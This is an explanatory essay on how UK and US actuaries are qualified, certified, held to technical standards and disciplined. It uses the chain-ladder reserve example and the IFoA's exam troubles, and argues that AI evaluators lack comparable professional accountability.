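# Actuarial professional standards and discipline as a model for holding AI evaluators to account

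## What actuaries and AI evaluators do, and the terms used for professional control

An actuary estimates the cost of uncertain future events, such as deaths, car accidents, lawsuits and pensioners living longer than expected. Insurers, pension funds and governments pay for these estimates and act on them, often years before anyone can tell whether they were right. An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system, or checks safety claims made by the company that builds it (the developer), and reports a judgement that others rely on. A qualified UK actuary who does careless work can end up before a disciplinary tribunal, but there is no such tribunal for AI evaluators because AI evaluation is not yet an organised profession. The UK government would like a profession to develop around this kind of work, and its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out some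 first steps. Actuaries already have a working system for policing opinions that the client cannot easily check.

### Estimating a bill that has not arrived

In the UK, anyone who does actuarial work may use the word "actuary". The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) is the chartered body that examines, regulates and disciplines actuaries, and only its qualified members may use the title "Chartered Actuary" (IFoA, *Chartered Actuary*). According to its *Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), the IFoA had 19,262 qualified members and 14,607 students worldwide in February 2026.

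Actuaries in insurance commonly estimate unpaid claims. Suppose an insurer closes its books on 31 December 2020. Some customers who had accidents during the year are still waiting to be paid, and others have not yet reported theirs. The insurer has to include an estimate of what it owes both groups in its accounts and set that amount aside as a reserve.

Hardy (2022), in *Outstanding Claims Reserves*, a study note for the exams of the US Society of Actuaries, works through a case of this kind. By the end of 2020 the insurer has paid 7,014 in claims for that year's accidents. The actuary estimates the final bill from how earlier years turned out. For accidents in 2011, the insurer had paid 4,360 by the end of that year and 7,950 by the time it closed the last claim nine years later. Across the 2011 to 2019 accident years, total payments by the end of the second year were 1.4357 times total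 payments by the end of the first. Multiplying 7,014 by 1.4357 gives 10,070, the predicted running total for the end of 2021. Further ratios from the same history bring the predicted total to 10,817 by the end of 2022 and to a final 11,413 in 2029. After subtracting the 7,014 already paid, the insurer still owes an estimated 4,399. Actuaries call this method the chain ladder.

The arithmetic is easy, but the actuary has to judge whether the 2020 claims will behave like the older ones, which varied. In Hardy's data, the first ratio ranged from 1.33 for the 2015 accidents to 1.65 for those of 2012. Using the low ratio instead of the average, and leaving the later ratios unchanged, cuts the reserve for 2020 to about 3,600. Using the high ratio raises it to about 6,100. The actuary cannot tell from the 2020 payments alone which is closer, and Hardy points out that the basic chain ladder does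 not include a measure of its uncertainty. The newest year also matters most because it accounts for about two-thirds of what the insurer owes on all ten accident years.

The insurer can fully check its estimate in 2029. By the end of 2021 it can compare actual second-year payments with the 3,056 that the method predicted, but an estimate that is wrong about slow injury claims can seem accurate for a long time. How long depends on the type of insurance. Insurers settle around 40% of motor claims in the calendar year of the accident. In medical malpractice they settle only about 1% of eventual losses that quickly, partly because patients may not discover an injury for years.

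A wrong reserve does damage in the meantime. *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010), a textbook for the US Casualty Actuarial Society, explains that an insurer that underestimates its old claims may conclude that it can afford to charge less. It then cuts its prices, wins customers, and takes on more business at a loss. Meanwhile, investors think the company is stronger than it is, and the regulator may step in too late to help. An insurer that overestimates its claims may raise prices unnecessarily or abandon a sound line of business.

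After several American property and casualty insurers failed in the 1970s, many of them with inadequate reserves, the national association of state insurance regulators recommended that companies file an opinion on their claim reserves. Since 1990 it has required most such insurers to obtain a signed opinion from a qualified actuary. Friedland adds that since 1993 the insurer's board, or its equivalent, has had to appoint that actuary.

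### Testing an AI system

An AI evaluator might give a model a set of hacking tasks and record how far it gets, use prompts to try to get around its safeguards, or look for signs that it deceives its users. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into drawing out the most a model can do, for example by better prompts, extra tools or further training. A model that fails a task may succeed if the evaluator tries harder to elicit the ability. The evaluator has to decide when to stop, and then judge from the result how dangerous the model could be in the real world.

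Some evaluators also check developers' claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. It uses "audit" for a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance about such claims or about compliance with a standard. The paper argues for more auditing, and some of its authors work for organisations that do this work, so they have an interest in its proposals. It still gives the most detailed account of current practice we have.

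The UK government uses "AI assurance" as an umbrella term for this work. Its *Introduction to AI assurance* describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The term covers much more than tests for catastrophic danger and includes, for example, checking a bank's lending software for bias. The government estimates that the British AI assurance sector has 524 companies and employs about 12,500 people.

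Evaluators of the most advanced AI models work for developers, government institutes, non-profits and commercial testing firms. The main government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tests before release have found problems that developers then fixed. One of the non-profits, METR, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

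Outside evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Most have only an ordinary user's access. Brundage and colleagues report that when a developer grants more, it usually does so under a one-off confidential contract, and it can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the evaluator publishes.

Suppose an AI evaluator carelessly runs too few tests, misses a dangerous ability and reports that the model looks safe. If the error comes to light, the developer may hire someone else or start a dispute under the contract. Other clients may hear of it, and an in-house tester may lose their job. Even the loss of reputation is uncertain, though, because developers sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them publicly. No professional body exists to hear an outsider's complaint, demand an explanation or strike the evaluator off. Brundage and colleagues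 list penalties for negligent or misleading audits among the jobs that governments should take on. Britain does not yet have even a code of conduct for this work. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists a voluntary code of ethics among the things that a new government-backed consortium will develop.

Evaluators who belong to another profession are a small exception, because they remain bound by its rules. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Regulatory Board Report 2023–2025* records updated guidance, approved in November 2024, on how members' professional obligations apply when their work involves data science or AI. An actuary on an AI testing team therefore answers to the IFoA, while a computer scientist on the same team probably answers only to an employer.

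### What the two jobs have in common

Actuaries and AI evaluators both make judgements under uncertainty that a layperson could mistake for measurements. An actuary chooses a ratio and an evaluator chooses when to stop testing, and a different choice can change the conclusion. The party under examination often pays for the opinion or controls access to the evidence, and it has an obvious preference about the result. For example, an insurer short of capital would like a low reserve, and a developer with a launch date would like a clean report. The people who stand to lose most from a bad opinion (policyholders and pensioners, or anyone a dangerous model might harm) have no say in who writes it.

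Unlike AI evaluators, actuaries usually have long records of past outcomes. Hardy's imaginary actuary has ten years of payments to work from, including one year with every claim closed. The records for death rates are far larger, and the IFoA owns a subsidiary, Continuous Mortality Investigation Limited, whose only work is to collect and analyse data on death and illness for insurers and pension schemes. An actuary can therefore test a method against what happened, and critics can check the actuary's work in the same way.

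An AI evaluator has little of this. The model under test may be a few weeks old, and the developer may alter it after the test without inviting the evaluator back. Some records exist, such as the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms and failures. Brundage and colleagues checked whether their list of risks covered its 300 most recent entries. But a log of incidents can't replace a series of predictions with known results, and the worst outcomes that evaluators worry about have few precedents or none. If an evaluator calls a model safe and no disaster follows, the evaluator may have been right or just lucky. The science of AI evaluation also has its own weaknesses.

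Actuaries, like AI evaluators, sometimes lack reliable past data. When they price insurance against cyberattacks, for example, the threat keeps changing, so old losses are a poor guide to new ones. But a disciplinary panel deciding whether an actuary's assumption was reasonable can usually check it against past data. A panel judging an AI evaluator would more often have to rely on what other evaluators were doing at the time.

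### Certification, registration, licensing and accreditation

People who want more control over AI evaluators use these four words freely, and they do not always mean the same things by them.

Certification is a statement by an organization that a person has met a standard of knowledge or skill. One example is the AI governance certificate from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It may help its holder get a job, but nobody needs it to do the work.

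Registered practitioners must follow a code of conduct for as long as they remain on the register, and whoever keeps the register can remove them. IFoA membership works this way. An expelled member loses the title Chartered Actuary but could still do much actuarial work and use the word "actuary".

Licensing is a legal ban on doing the work without permission, as in dentistry. Actuarial work in the UK is mostly unlicensed, except for reserved roles, which are tasks that law or regulation allows only a qualified person to perform. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Financial services must confront 'uncomfortable tensions' in the Gen AI era* (2026) mentions one of the statutory roles of the institute's members, giving actuarial opinions for the firms that manage underwriting at the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

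Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. UKAS confirms that the certifier is competent, and the certifier confirms that the company's management system meets the standard, but neither step requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

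Governments use these terms differently. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US states, warns that many occupations called "certified" are actually licensed, because nobody may provide the service without the certificate. Registration, as the guide defines it, is a weak form of control because it does not protect a job title. The UK government uses "professional registration" for something much more demanding, an assessment of a person's skills and experience against professional standards by a regulated authority. Vermont's statutes (2020) define certification as a right to a title that nobody else may lawfully use. A proposal for "certified AI auditors" could mean any of these, so it helps to ask whether people without the certificate may still do the work and whether the issuer can withdraw it for misconduct.

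### The actuarial system in outline

The UK system combines several of these controls. An actuary qualifies through the IFoA's exams and a period of work experience, and needs a further permission, the practising certificate, for certain senior regulated roles. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which also regulates auditors, writes the Technical Actuarial Standards (TASs) that govern the quality of the work. The IFoA writes the Actuaries' Code, an ethical code that binds all its members. It also handles most complaints, while the FRC takes disciplinary cases that raise important issues of public interest. The FRC also oversees how the IFoA regulates its members, under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the FRC and the Institute and Faculty*, a voluntary agreement that either side may end.

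In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board issues Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs), the counterpart of the TASs, and the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD) investigates complaints. The ABCD can recommend a penalty, but the membership bodies decide whether to impose it. The American Academy of Actuaries' *ABCD Members* lists these bodies as the Academy itself, the American Society of Enrolled Actuaries, the Casualty Actuarial Society, the Conference of Consulting Actuaries and the Society of Actuaries. European law places requirements on the insurer instead. The Solvency II article set out in the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority's *Actuarial function* requires every insurer the directive covers to have an effective actuarial function, whose duties include comparing its best estimates against experience.

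## How an actuary qualifies: exams, work experience and practising certificates

The IFoA checks actuaries when they qualify, and again if they want a role that needs a practising certificate. According to *The Financial Reporting Council's report on its supervision of the professional bodies* (2026), there were 1,082 certificate holders at the end of 2025, about one for every 18 of the IFoA's qualified members worldwide.

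### From student to Fellow

Candidates normally join the IFoA as student members before they sit its exams. From then on they must follow the Actuaries' Code, in exams as well as at work, so the IFoA can discipline them before they qualify. Under the IFoA's *Assessment Regulations* (2025), candidates must pass ten subjects to qualify as an Associate and thirteen to qualify as a Fellow.

| Stage | Subjects | Who must pass them |
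|---|---|---|
| Core Principles | Actuarial statistics; risk modelling and survival analysis; actuarial mathematics; financial engineering and loss reserving; business finance; business economics; business management | Associates and Fellows: all seven |
| Core Practices | Actuarial practice; modelling; communication | Associates and Fellows: all three |
| Specialist Principles | Health and care; life insurance; pensions; investment; financial derivatives; general insurance reserving; general insurance pricing; enterprise risk management; banking; or a master's-level thesis | Fellows: two |
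| Specialist Advanced | Health and care; life insurance; general insurance; pensions; investment; banking; or a research master's thesis | Fellows: one |

The first four subjects cover the mathematics, including the loss reserving that Hardy's insurer needed. Each has a paper of 3 hours 20 minutes and a shorter one based on practical problems. The Core Practices subjects are closer to the job. One of the two actuarial practice papers is a case study, the modelling exam has two long problem-based papers, and communication has its own exam. Someone who takes the exam route to Fellowship sits 18 timed papers lasting almost 54 hours, plus coursework and a computer test in business management.

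Fellows choose their specialist subjects, but the title "Fellow" does not show which ones. One Fellow may have specialised in pensions and another in pricing car insurance.

Candidates can skip some exams if they have already covered the material, usually at university. The IFoA grants these exemptions at every stage except Specialist Advanced. The IFoA's *Lifelong learning* reports 74 agreements with 50 universities whose courses can earn them. One student quoted in the IFoA's *Qualify and learn* earned exemptions from six of the seven Core Principles subjects during an undergraduate degree. The IFoA inspects these courses, and in 2025–26 it renewed its accreditation of 54 degree programmes, but it relies on universities to set and mark much of the basic testing. Members of some overseas actuarial bodies can also become Fellows under mutual recognition agreements, without sitting the IFoA's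 exams.

The IFoA also trains members in professional conduct, using filmed scenarios and webinars. Its 2025 material covered topics such as power differences between colleagues and advice that misjudges climate risk. After qualifying, members normally have to complete 15 hours of professional development a year. They also take part in "reflective practice discussions", in which they review what they have learned and plan what to learn next.

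All this takes most people more than six years. For *Time to qualify as an IFoA actuary*, Lee (2023) took 415 people from the IFoA's lists of new qualifiers for August 2020 to December 2022 and looked up online, mainly on LinkedIn, when each had started actuarial work. The 307 new Fellows took a median of 6.63 years and a mean of 7.42, and the 108 new Associates took a median of 5.54. Lee deliberately included people who reached both levels during the period, and without them the medians fall to 6.09 years for Fellows and 4.21 for Associates.

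These figures exclude time at university because Lee counted from the first actuarial job. They also cover only people who qualified, leaving out those who gave up or are still resitting exams.

### Five years without invigilators

The IFoA moved its exams online in 2020, when the pandemic made exam halls impractical. Candidates had no invigilator and could use books and the open web (IFoA, 2024). This made the exams easier for students around the world to take, but it also made it easier to get help from a friend or, later, an AI chatbot. The IFoA relied on checks after the exam to catch candidates who got such help.

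The IFoA kept this format through 2024, well after the lockdowns had ended. On 8 October that year it acknowledged that some candidates had cheated, though it did not say how many. It was also investigating specific allegations about the September exams, in which different groups had taken the same paper at different times, so anyone in an early group could have passed the questions on. The IFoA responded with a statistical check that flags groups with unusual results, and announced stricter rules for April 2025. Candidates would still work online, but would have to show photo identification, keep a camera and microphone on throughout, and all start at the same time. They would no longer be allowed to use books, notes or other websites.

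Before the April 2025 exams, the IFoA had to move most candidates into exam centres at short notice, without a choice of centre, because of what it called "significant technology issues". In the IFoA's *April 2025 exam experience feedback* (2025), candidates rated their satisfaction at 5.33 out of 10, down from 7.48 a year earlier. The IFoA apologised in *September 2025 exam delivery* (2025). It had absorbed the extra cost of the April session, but it raised fees by 10% for the next one.

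That session also had problems on 8 September, when the exam platform ran slowly and many candidates for two papers, in risk modelling and actuarial practice, started late. The IFoA (2025) took the delays into account when marking. According to the IFoA's *September 2025 Exam Experience Survey findings* (2026), overall satisfaction recovered to 6.19, but candidates rated technical reliability lowest of everything in the survey.

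The IFoA ran a deficit of £4.8 million in 2025/26, after a surplus of £2.1 million the year before. It blamed the deficit on the unbudgeted cost of exam centres in both sessions and the revenue it lost when candidates took a refund in April and put off their exams.

For April 2026 the institute planned to seat 80% of candidates in exam centres and supervise the other 20% remotely. Board minutes from March 2026 record concern about disruption to centres in the Middle East, and managers were working on reserve papers, alternative sittings and refunds (IFoA, 2026).

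The Regulatory Board of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), half of whose members are not actuaries, is meant to oversee the public-interest side of the exams. In its report for 2023–2025, the IFoA admitted that relevant information about education was still not always reaching the Board in time, and that it was unsettled what the Board's role in education should be. Outside oversight did not prevent the IFoA from running unsupervised exams for five years, even though the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) was overseeing how it regulated its members during that time.

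The FRC has since welcomed the return of invigilation and concluded that the disruption had not reduced student numbers or the rate at which people qualify. The IFoA's own totals fit that conclusion less well. New Fellows fell by about 12%, from at least 983 the year before to 865 in 2025–26, and new Associates fell by about 18%, from at least 913 to 748. Some of the fall may come from candidates who deferred and will qualify later.

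Invigilation also can't show which earlier passes were honest. Someone who passed most of their exams at home between 2020 and 2024 holds the same title as someone who passed under supervision, so an employer can't use the title to tell them apart. The IFoA can still discipline a member for cheating, but only with evidence against that person.

### Practising certificates

The IFoA requires a certificate for continuing reserved roles where the public could reasonably expect an extra check on competence. The IFoA's *Practising Certificates Handbook* (2026) lists seven:

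- scheme actuary to a defined benefit pension scheme, which promises its members a set income in retirement
- scheme actuary to a collective defined contribution scheme, which pools members' savings and pays an income that can rise or fall
- chief actuary of an authorised UK insurer
- small insurer chief actuary, at a life insurer
- appropriate actuary, also at a life insurer
- with-profits actuary, who advises a life insurer on policies that share in the profits of a fund
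- the actuary who signs an actuarial opinion for a Lloyd's syndicate

A member who takes one of these jobs without the right certificate can face disciplinary action. But the IFoA may let a successor start at once and obtain the certificate within 12 weeks if, for example, the previous actuary falls seriously ill.

Applicants previously had to show a set amount of technical experience. In 2021 the IFoA proposed judging them on their skills and abilities instead, and the new scheme took effect on 1 December 2022. The IFoA's *Practising certificates* (2022) presented the change as fairer and more inclusive.

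An applicant must be a Fellow and must have completed a UK training module for the role within the past two years. They must also disclose anything that bears on their suitability, such as a criminal conviction, an insolvency or an adverse finding by a regulator. The main part of the application is a written account of how they meet a list of competencies under five headings: communication, leadership and accountability, professionalism, knowledge, and technical skills. First-time applicants give a specific example for each competency, such as challenging a decision a board was about to make, or reviewing another actuary's work and giving a formal opinion on it. The examples can come from outside the kind of work the certificate covers, including from volunteering.

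A panel of experienced actuaries from the same field considers every first application without seeing the applicant's name. Applicants can ask for an interview and send a reference from another certificate holder, but neither is required. The IFoA aims to decide within 30 days. It can grant the certificate, refuse it, or grant it on condition that the applicant completes some training or mentoring. To speed up decisions, it cut the number of panel members needed for each one from four to three after a review in 2024. Applicants can appeal against a refusal or apply again later.

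The certificate costs £1,140 and lasts 12 months. For the first two renewals, the holder only declares that they still meet the criteria and reports any changes. At the third, they have to supply fresh evidence, and the cycle then repeats. According to the IFoA's *A guide to completing PC applications*, holders will usually need fewer than 300 words of evidence for each competency. In the IFoA's *Example Full Renewal PC Application Form*, an imaginary Lloyd's actuary demonstrates communication partly by describing how they gave opinions for three syndicates each year and presented the results to senior management. IFoA staff approve clear cases for renewal themselves and send doubtful ones to a panel.

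The IFoA is stricter about deadlines. If it has not processed a renewal by the time the old certificate expires, the holder has to resign from the role until the new certificate arrives. Holders must also do 30 hours of professional development a year, twice the normal amount, and the extra 15 must be technical and relevant to their role.

Some of this checking is moving to employers. The IFoA's Quality Assurance Scheme accredits organisations that employ actuaries, and had 42 members in its latest report. Certificate holders covered by the scheme follow their employer's development policy instead of completing the 15 extra hours. In December 2025 the IFoA was due to begin a pilot that gives staff at accredited organisations a simpler route to a certificate. It has also looked for duplication between certificates. The IFoA's *Proposals to create a single insurance standard*, open for comment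 until 6 November 2026, suggests that a chief actuary with both life and non-life business might need only one certificate if one side is small.

The FRC tests a sample of applications to check whether the IFoA follows its own rules. It found that the number of certificate holders had stayed broadly stable after the 2022 reform, with no sign of a shortage of actuaries for the reserved roles. This is some reassurance that the scheme is not shutting out too many people, but it does not show whether the new test selects better actuaries than the old one did.

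### Why reviewing actuaries no longer need a certificate

A reviewing actuary helps an outside auditor check a life insurer's figures. The IFoA required a practising certificate for this role until 2024. Of all the roles that have required one, it is the closest to an independent AI evaluator, because the reviewer examines somebody else's work and a third party relies on the result.

The IFoA's *Proposals for a revised APS L1* explains how the reviewing actuary role came to be certified. The financial regulator's rules once required a reviewing actuary for life insurance audits, and in December 2004 the IFoA began to require a certificate for the job. When the UK adopted the EU's Solvency II insurance rules, the role was removed from the rulebook. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers, still expects, but does not require, a life insurer's auditor to use a suitably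 qualified actuary who is independent of the insurer.

The 2022 reform made the certificate a worse fit for reviewers. They had never had a certificate of their own and needed a chief actuary's. Under the old scheme, the IFoA could issue a restricted version to someone with enough experience to review but not to be a chief actuary. The new scheme ended restricted certificates, so reviewers had to meet every competency for the chief actuary's broader job.

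The IFoA proposed to have no certificate, although it could have designed a narrower one. It argued that auditing standards already require auditors to evaluate the experts they use, and that reviewers of non-life insurers had never needed a certificate. Reviewers would also still have to follow the Actuaries' Code and the technical standards.

McGowan (2024), in *Practising Certificate requirements for the role of Reviewing Actuary*, a paper for the Regulatory Board, counted five consultation responses in favour and six against. Most opponents feared that people without the right knowledge would take on the work. Some respondents suggested a separate certificate for reviewers, since a certificate gives the auditor some comfort that the actuary is competent. Supporters said the auditor is best placed to judge. McGowan recommended going ahead because the responses had raised no new points.

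The Board had first approved the change in May 2018, but a year later postponed it to consider the FRC's position further. A passage on the FRC's views is redacted in the published paper, so outsiders cannot see what the FRC thought of the final proposal before the consultation. The paper does record that the FRC had no further comments after the consultation and supported new guidance for reviewers. The requirement ended on 2 April 2024, as announced in the IFoA's *Changes to Practising Certificate requirement for Reviewing Actuaries* (2024), and the guidance followed in June.

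The argument for removal depends on auditors being able to tell a good actuary from a bad one. Large audit firms probably can, since many employ actuaries. A government department or an insurer that wanted to hire an AI evaluator would be less likely to be able to judge one, and AI has no equivalent of the auditing standards that require auditors to check the actuary's competence.

### How the United States does it

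American actuaries also qualify through a series of exams and can become Associates or Fellows. The Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS), which examines actuaries in property and casualty insurance, publishes the number of candidates who pass each exam. When it introduced a new statistics exam in autumn 2015, 61 of 177 candidates passed, or 34.5%, according to CAS (2026). Two years later, 402 of 635 passed, or 63%. Pass rates like these show that many candidates fail, but they are a poor guide to an exam's standard. The rise could mean that candidates were better prepared for a familiar exam, or that the exam had become easier.

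The bigger difference comes after the exams, because no American committee issues practising certificates. Actuaries use the American Academy of Actuaries' US Qualification Standards to decide for themselves whether they are qualified to sign an opinion. To sign any statement of actuarial opinion, an actuary needs a recognised basic education, three years of responsible actuarial experience and 30 hours of relevant continuing education a year.

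Stricter rules apply to the opinions that insurers file with state regulators, including property and casualty insurers' reserve opinions. The signer must have studied the specific subjects the opinion covers and have three years' experience of that kind of work, reviewed by an actuary who was already qualified to do it. At least 15 hours of the signer's continuing education each year must be on those subjects.

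A British actuary needs permission before taking a reserved role, while an American one can sign without it but may have to justify doing so if somebody complains. The American method is cheaper to run and would be quicker to set up for a new profession. It also requires experience of the actual work, which the British scheme stopped requiring in 2022. But it depends on a disciplinary body that can act when someone wrongly claims to be qualified, and AI evaluators have no such body.

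### What the exams and certificates can screen for

Exams are a good way to test whether someone knows the methods and can apply them under time pressure, partly because much of the material is settled. For example, every competent candidate given the same table of past claims and the same averaging rule should get the same chain ladder estimate. A case study can test judgement to some extent, but the candidate isn't under pressure to please a client or keep a fee. An exam for AI evaluators would have less settled material to draw on, and a three-hour paper could not easily test the most important part of the job, which is deciding when a model has been tested hard enough.

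The practising certificate is meant to cover what exams miss, such as whether an actuary can stand up to a board, but it relies on weak evidence. Applicants choose and write up their own examples, and the IFoA asks them to leave out details that would identify them, their employer or their client. This protects against favouritism and grudges, but makes it hard for a panel to compare applicants' accounts with their actual work. During the application process, no one routinely reads an applicant's past reports or checks old estimates against what happened. The IFoA also ignores disciplinary proceedings against an applicant until they end in an adverse finding. This is fair to the innocent, but it lets an actuary under investigation obtain or renew a certificate in the meantime. The IFoA can revoke a certificate if it learns something that raises serious concern about the quality of the holder's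 work.

The IFoA's handbook leaves it to whoever makes the appointment, such as the trustees of a pension scheme or the directors of an insurer, to decide whether a certificate holder can do a particular job. The IFoA does not claim that the certificate proves this. In some cases regulators also decide. The PRA, for example, has to approve an insurer's chief actuary. Otherwise the organisation that needs the opinion chooses who gives it, and directors who want a low reserve can look for the certificate holder most likely to agree with them.

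## Technical actuarial standards: what an actuary must justify and disclose

The FRC's technical standards cover how actuaries do their work and what they must tell the people who rely on it. All IFoA members must follow the standards, and a breach can count as evidence of misconduct.

### What TAS 100 covers

The general standard is the FRC's *TAS 100*, whose current version (2023) applies to "technical actuarial work" completed on or after 1 July 2023. Work qualifies if actuarial methods are central to it and it involves judgement, or if the actuary presents it in a way that could reasonably lead the client to take it for actuarial work. The work must relate to UK operations, or to overseas operations that report into the UK, but the actuary can be anywhere, so an IFoA member in Mumbai who estimates reserves for a British insurer has to comply. A data scientist who is not an IFoA member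 can do the same calculation without following TAS 100, unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

The FRC's technical actuarial standards exist so that the "intended user" of actuarial work, the person whose decision it is meant to help, can place a high degree of reliance on it. The FRC uses "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for its expectations about how to meet them. Actuaries can depart from a "should", but if the departure is material they have to justify it, record the justification and show that they still met the underlying requirement. Something is material if it could influence the user's decision, and the FRC accepts that this is a matter of judgement.

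### The seven principles

The first principle, on risk identification, was new in 2023. Actuaries must consider the material risks they could reasonably be expected to know about when they do the work, including how those risks are connected and how they might change. The FRC (2023) gave climate change as an example when it announced the new version. Limiting the duty to what an actuary could reasonably be expected to know at the time gives some protection against criticism in hindsight.

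The principle on judgement comes closest to addressing the problem of a client who cannot check the actuary's answer. Actuaries must have reasons for their material judgements and must consider credible alternative methods, models, data and assumptions. Their reasons should be detailed enough for a peer reviewer, auditor or regulator to decide whether the judgement was reasonable. If a decision based on the judgement will last for some time, the actuary must also state what circumstances would call for a review.

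An actuary's data must be accurate, complete and appropriate enough for the purpose. The actuary has to check it and look for bias, for example from excluding unusually large claims. If the data is poor, the actuary should try to improve it and work out how much the remaining problems affect the result.

Assumptions must be appropriate both individually and as a set. A valuation can be badly wrong if ten assumptions are each slightly optimistic, even if an actuary could defend each one alone. The actuary should also consider whether anyone has adjusted an assumption "to reflect a desired outcome".

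Actuaries must understand the models they use and their limitations, and make sure there are suitable controls and tests. They should check whether a model consistently estimates too high or too low, and whether it adequately accounts for extreme events.

The last two principles cover documentation and communications. Documentation must record the data, assumptions, judgements and model tests in enough detail for a technically competent person to assess the work later. Communications must suit the user's knowledge. The actuary must name the intended user and whoever commissioned the work, confirm material oral advice in writing, and leave out minor details that obscure important ones. An actuary who learns that the user has misunderstood must correct the misunderstanding.

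Material actuarial information must include a statement by the actuary that it complies with TAS 100. The actuary must justify to the user any material qualification in that statement and, on request, show the user the evidence of compliance. TAS 100 does not require anyone else to check the statement before the report goes out.

All this would be too much work for a quick calculation, so the FRC lets actuaries scale their effort to the decision at stake and the likely benefit to the user. Under the FRC's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) on models, a checklist and a review by the model's owner may be enough for a very low-risk model, while a very high-risk one may need the most independent validation available, a full set of tests and a report to senior management. The FRC describes its *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2025) on proportionality as "persuasive not prescriptive", so actuaries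 must decide how much work is enough and defend that decision if someone challenges it.

### A reserve that rises by 12%

With the average ratio of 1.4357, Hardy's insurer needed a reserve of 4,399 for its 2020 accidents. Suppose the actuary hears that the claims department was short of staff in late 2020 and paid claims more slowly than usual. If so, more of the payments will fall in 2021, and a ratio of 1.50 might be better. The table shows the effect of using 1.50 or 1.40 instead, with the later ratios unchanged.

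| First-year ratio | Predicted final bill | Reserve | Change in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 11,129 | 4,115 | −6.5% |
| 1.4357 (average) | 11,413 | 4,399 | – |
| 1.50 | 11,924 | 4,910 | +11.6% |

Raising the ratio by 4.5% increases the reserve by 11.6%, or 511. The reserve rises by a larger percentage than the ratio because the 7,014 already paid is fixed, so the whole increase falls on the unpaid part.

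Whether 511 is material depends on the insurer. If it has 5,000 more capital than its regulator requires, the board might do nothing differently. If it has only 400 to spare, the higher reserve would take it below the requirement, and the actuary has to raise the issue.

If the difference is material and the actuary keeps the average, TAS 100 requires the report to the board to contain enough information to support that judgement. The FRC expects this to include how the actuary chose 1.4357, what alternatives they considered, and how far the reserve would move under a different choice. The actuary should also explain what "central estimate" means, since actuaries might use the term for either the average of possible outcomes or the middle one. If last year's report used a different ratio, this year's should explain the change. If the reserve includes a margin for caution, the board should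 be able to tell how cautious the reserve is.

The board would then know that slower payments could add 511 to the reserve, but not necessarily how likely that is, because TAS 100 does not require the actuary to estimate its probability. Still, AI evaluators have no comparable duty to disclose how their conclusions might change with more elicitation.

The finance director might instead tell the actuary to use 1.33, the lowest ratio in the insurer's history, which would cut the reserve by nearly a fifth. An actuary who thinks this ratio is inappropriate must consider whether using it has a material effect. If it does, the report should give the size of the effect and make clear that someone else set the assumption. TAS 100 does not require the actuary to refuse, although the Actuaries' Code may give them reason to. A board that reads the report carefully will find the warning, but the lower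 figure may still go into the accounts.

### Standards for particular fields

The FRC sets additional requirements for some kinds of work. TAS 200 covers insurance, TAS 300 most pensions, TAS 310 collective defined contribution pensions, and TAS 400 funeral plan trusts. Actuaries in these fields must also follow TAS 100. When the FRC revised TAS 200, it removed provisions that the new TAS 100 already covered. Respondents welcomed the shorter text, but some did not fully understand what the new provisions required, so the FRC redrafted parts of it.

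TAS 310 is an example of how a standard changes. The government decided to let unrelated employers join the same collective defined contribution scheme from 31 July 2026. These schemes must achieve "actuarial equivalence", meaning that the pension rights members build up have the same expected value as the contributions paid in. Age makes this difficult, because a contribution for a 25-year-old has about 40 years to grow, while one for a 60-year-old has only a few. If both buy the same amount of pension, the younger member subsidises the older one.

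The FRC published draft changes in February 2026 and took comments until 23 March. It received 13 written responses, mostly from consultancies, and held seven meetings with respondents. According to the FRC's *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* (2026), every response came from the industry, whose actuaries would have to apply the standard, so the FRC did not hear directly from the savers the standard is meant to protect.

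Much of the argument was about single words. The draft required actuaries to consider "all material rating factors", meaning characteristics such as age that affect the value of a pension. Respondents feared that this could include almost anything, including characteristics the scheme had no data on. The FRC deleted "all" and explained that an actuary without the data could describe the likely subsidy in words instead of calculating it.

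Four respondents thought the standard should require actuaries to use age, or at least consider it, while three opposed naming any factors. The FRC agreed with the three because it saw a fixed list as inconsistent with a principles-based standard. An actuary who left age out would still have to consider it and explain the resulting subsidy. Four respondents also asked for a one-year limit on how long a pension accrual rate could apply before being recalculated. The FRC rejected the limit but kept a requirement to consider the subsidies that a longer period might cause.

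The FRC was stricter on other points. The draft told actuaries to base their equivalence calculations on the assumptions that they "would be expected" to use in a valuation on that date. Several respondents said this wording was ambiguous. The final text, the FRC's *Technical Actuarial Standard 310* (2026), requires actuaries to use the assumptions from the most recent valuation, with two limited exceptions. An actuary therefore cannot use one set of assumptions for the valuation and more convenient ones to set members' benefits.

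TAS 310 also goes further than TAS 100 on uncertainty. When advising on a scheme's design, actuaries should estimate the probability that pensions will be cut or will fail to keep up with inflation, and describe typical situations in which this would happen. They should normally use a model that simulates many possible futures. This gives the people running the scheme an idea of how likely a bad outcome is, which Hardy's board might not get.

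The FRC published the final standard on 10 July, three weeks before it took effect. Most respondents had wanted it as early as possible because actuaries were already working on the new schemes.

### Peer review

The IFoA's own rules on checking work are in *APS X2*, an Actuarial Profession Standard that first took effect in 2015. The current version dates from 30 January 2026. Members must consider whether someone else should review their work, and should arrange a review where that is appropriate and proportionate. They must also consider independent peer review, by someone who had no other part in the work and has the experience and expertise to have taken responsibility for it.

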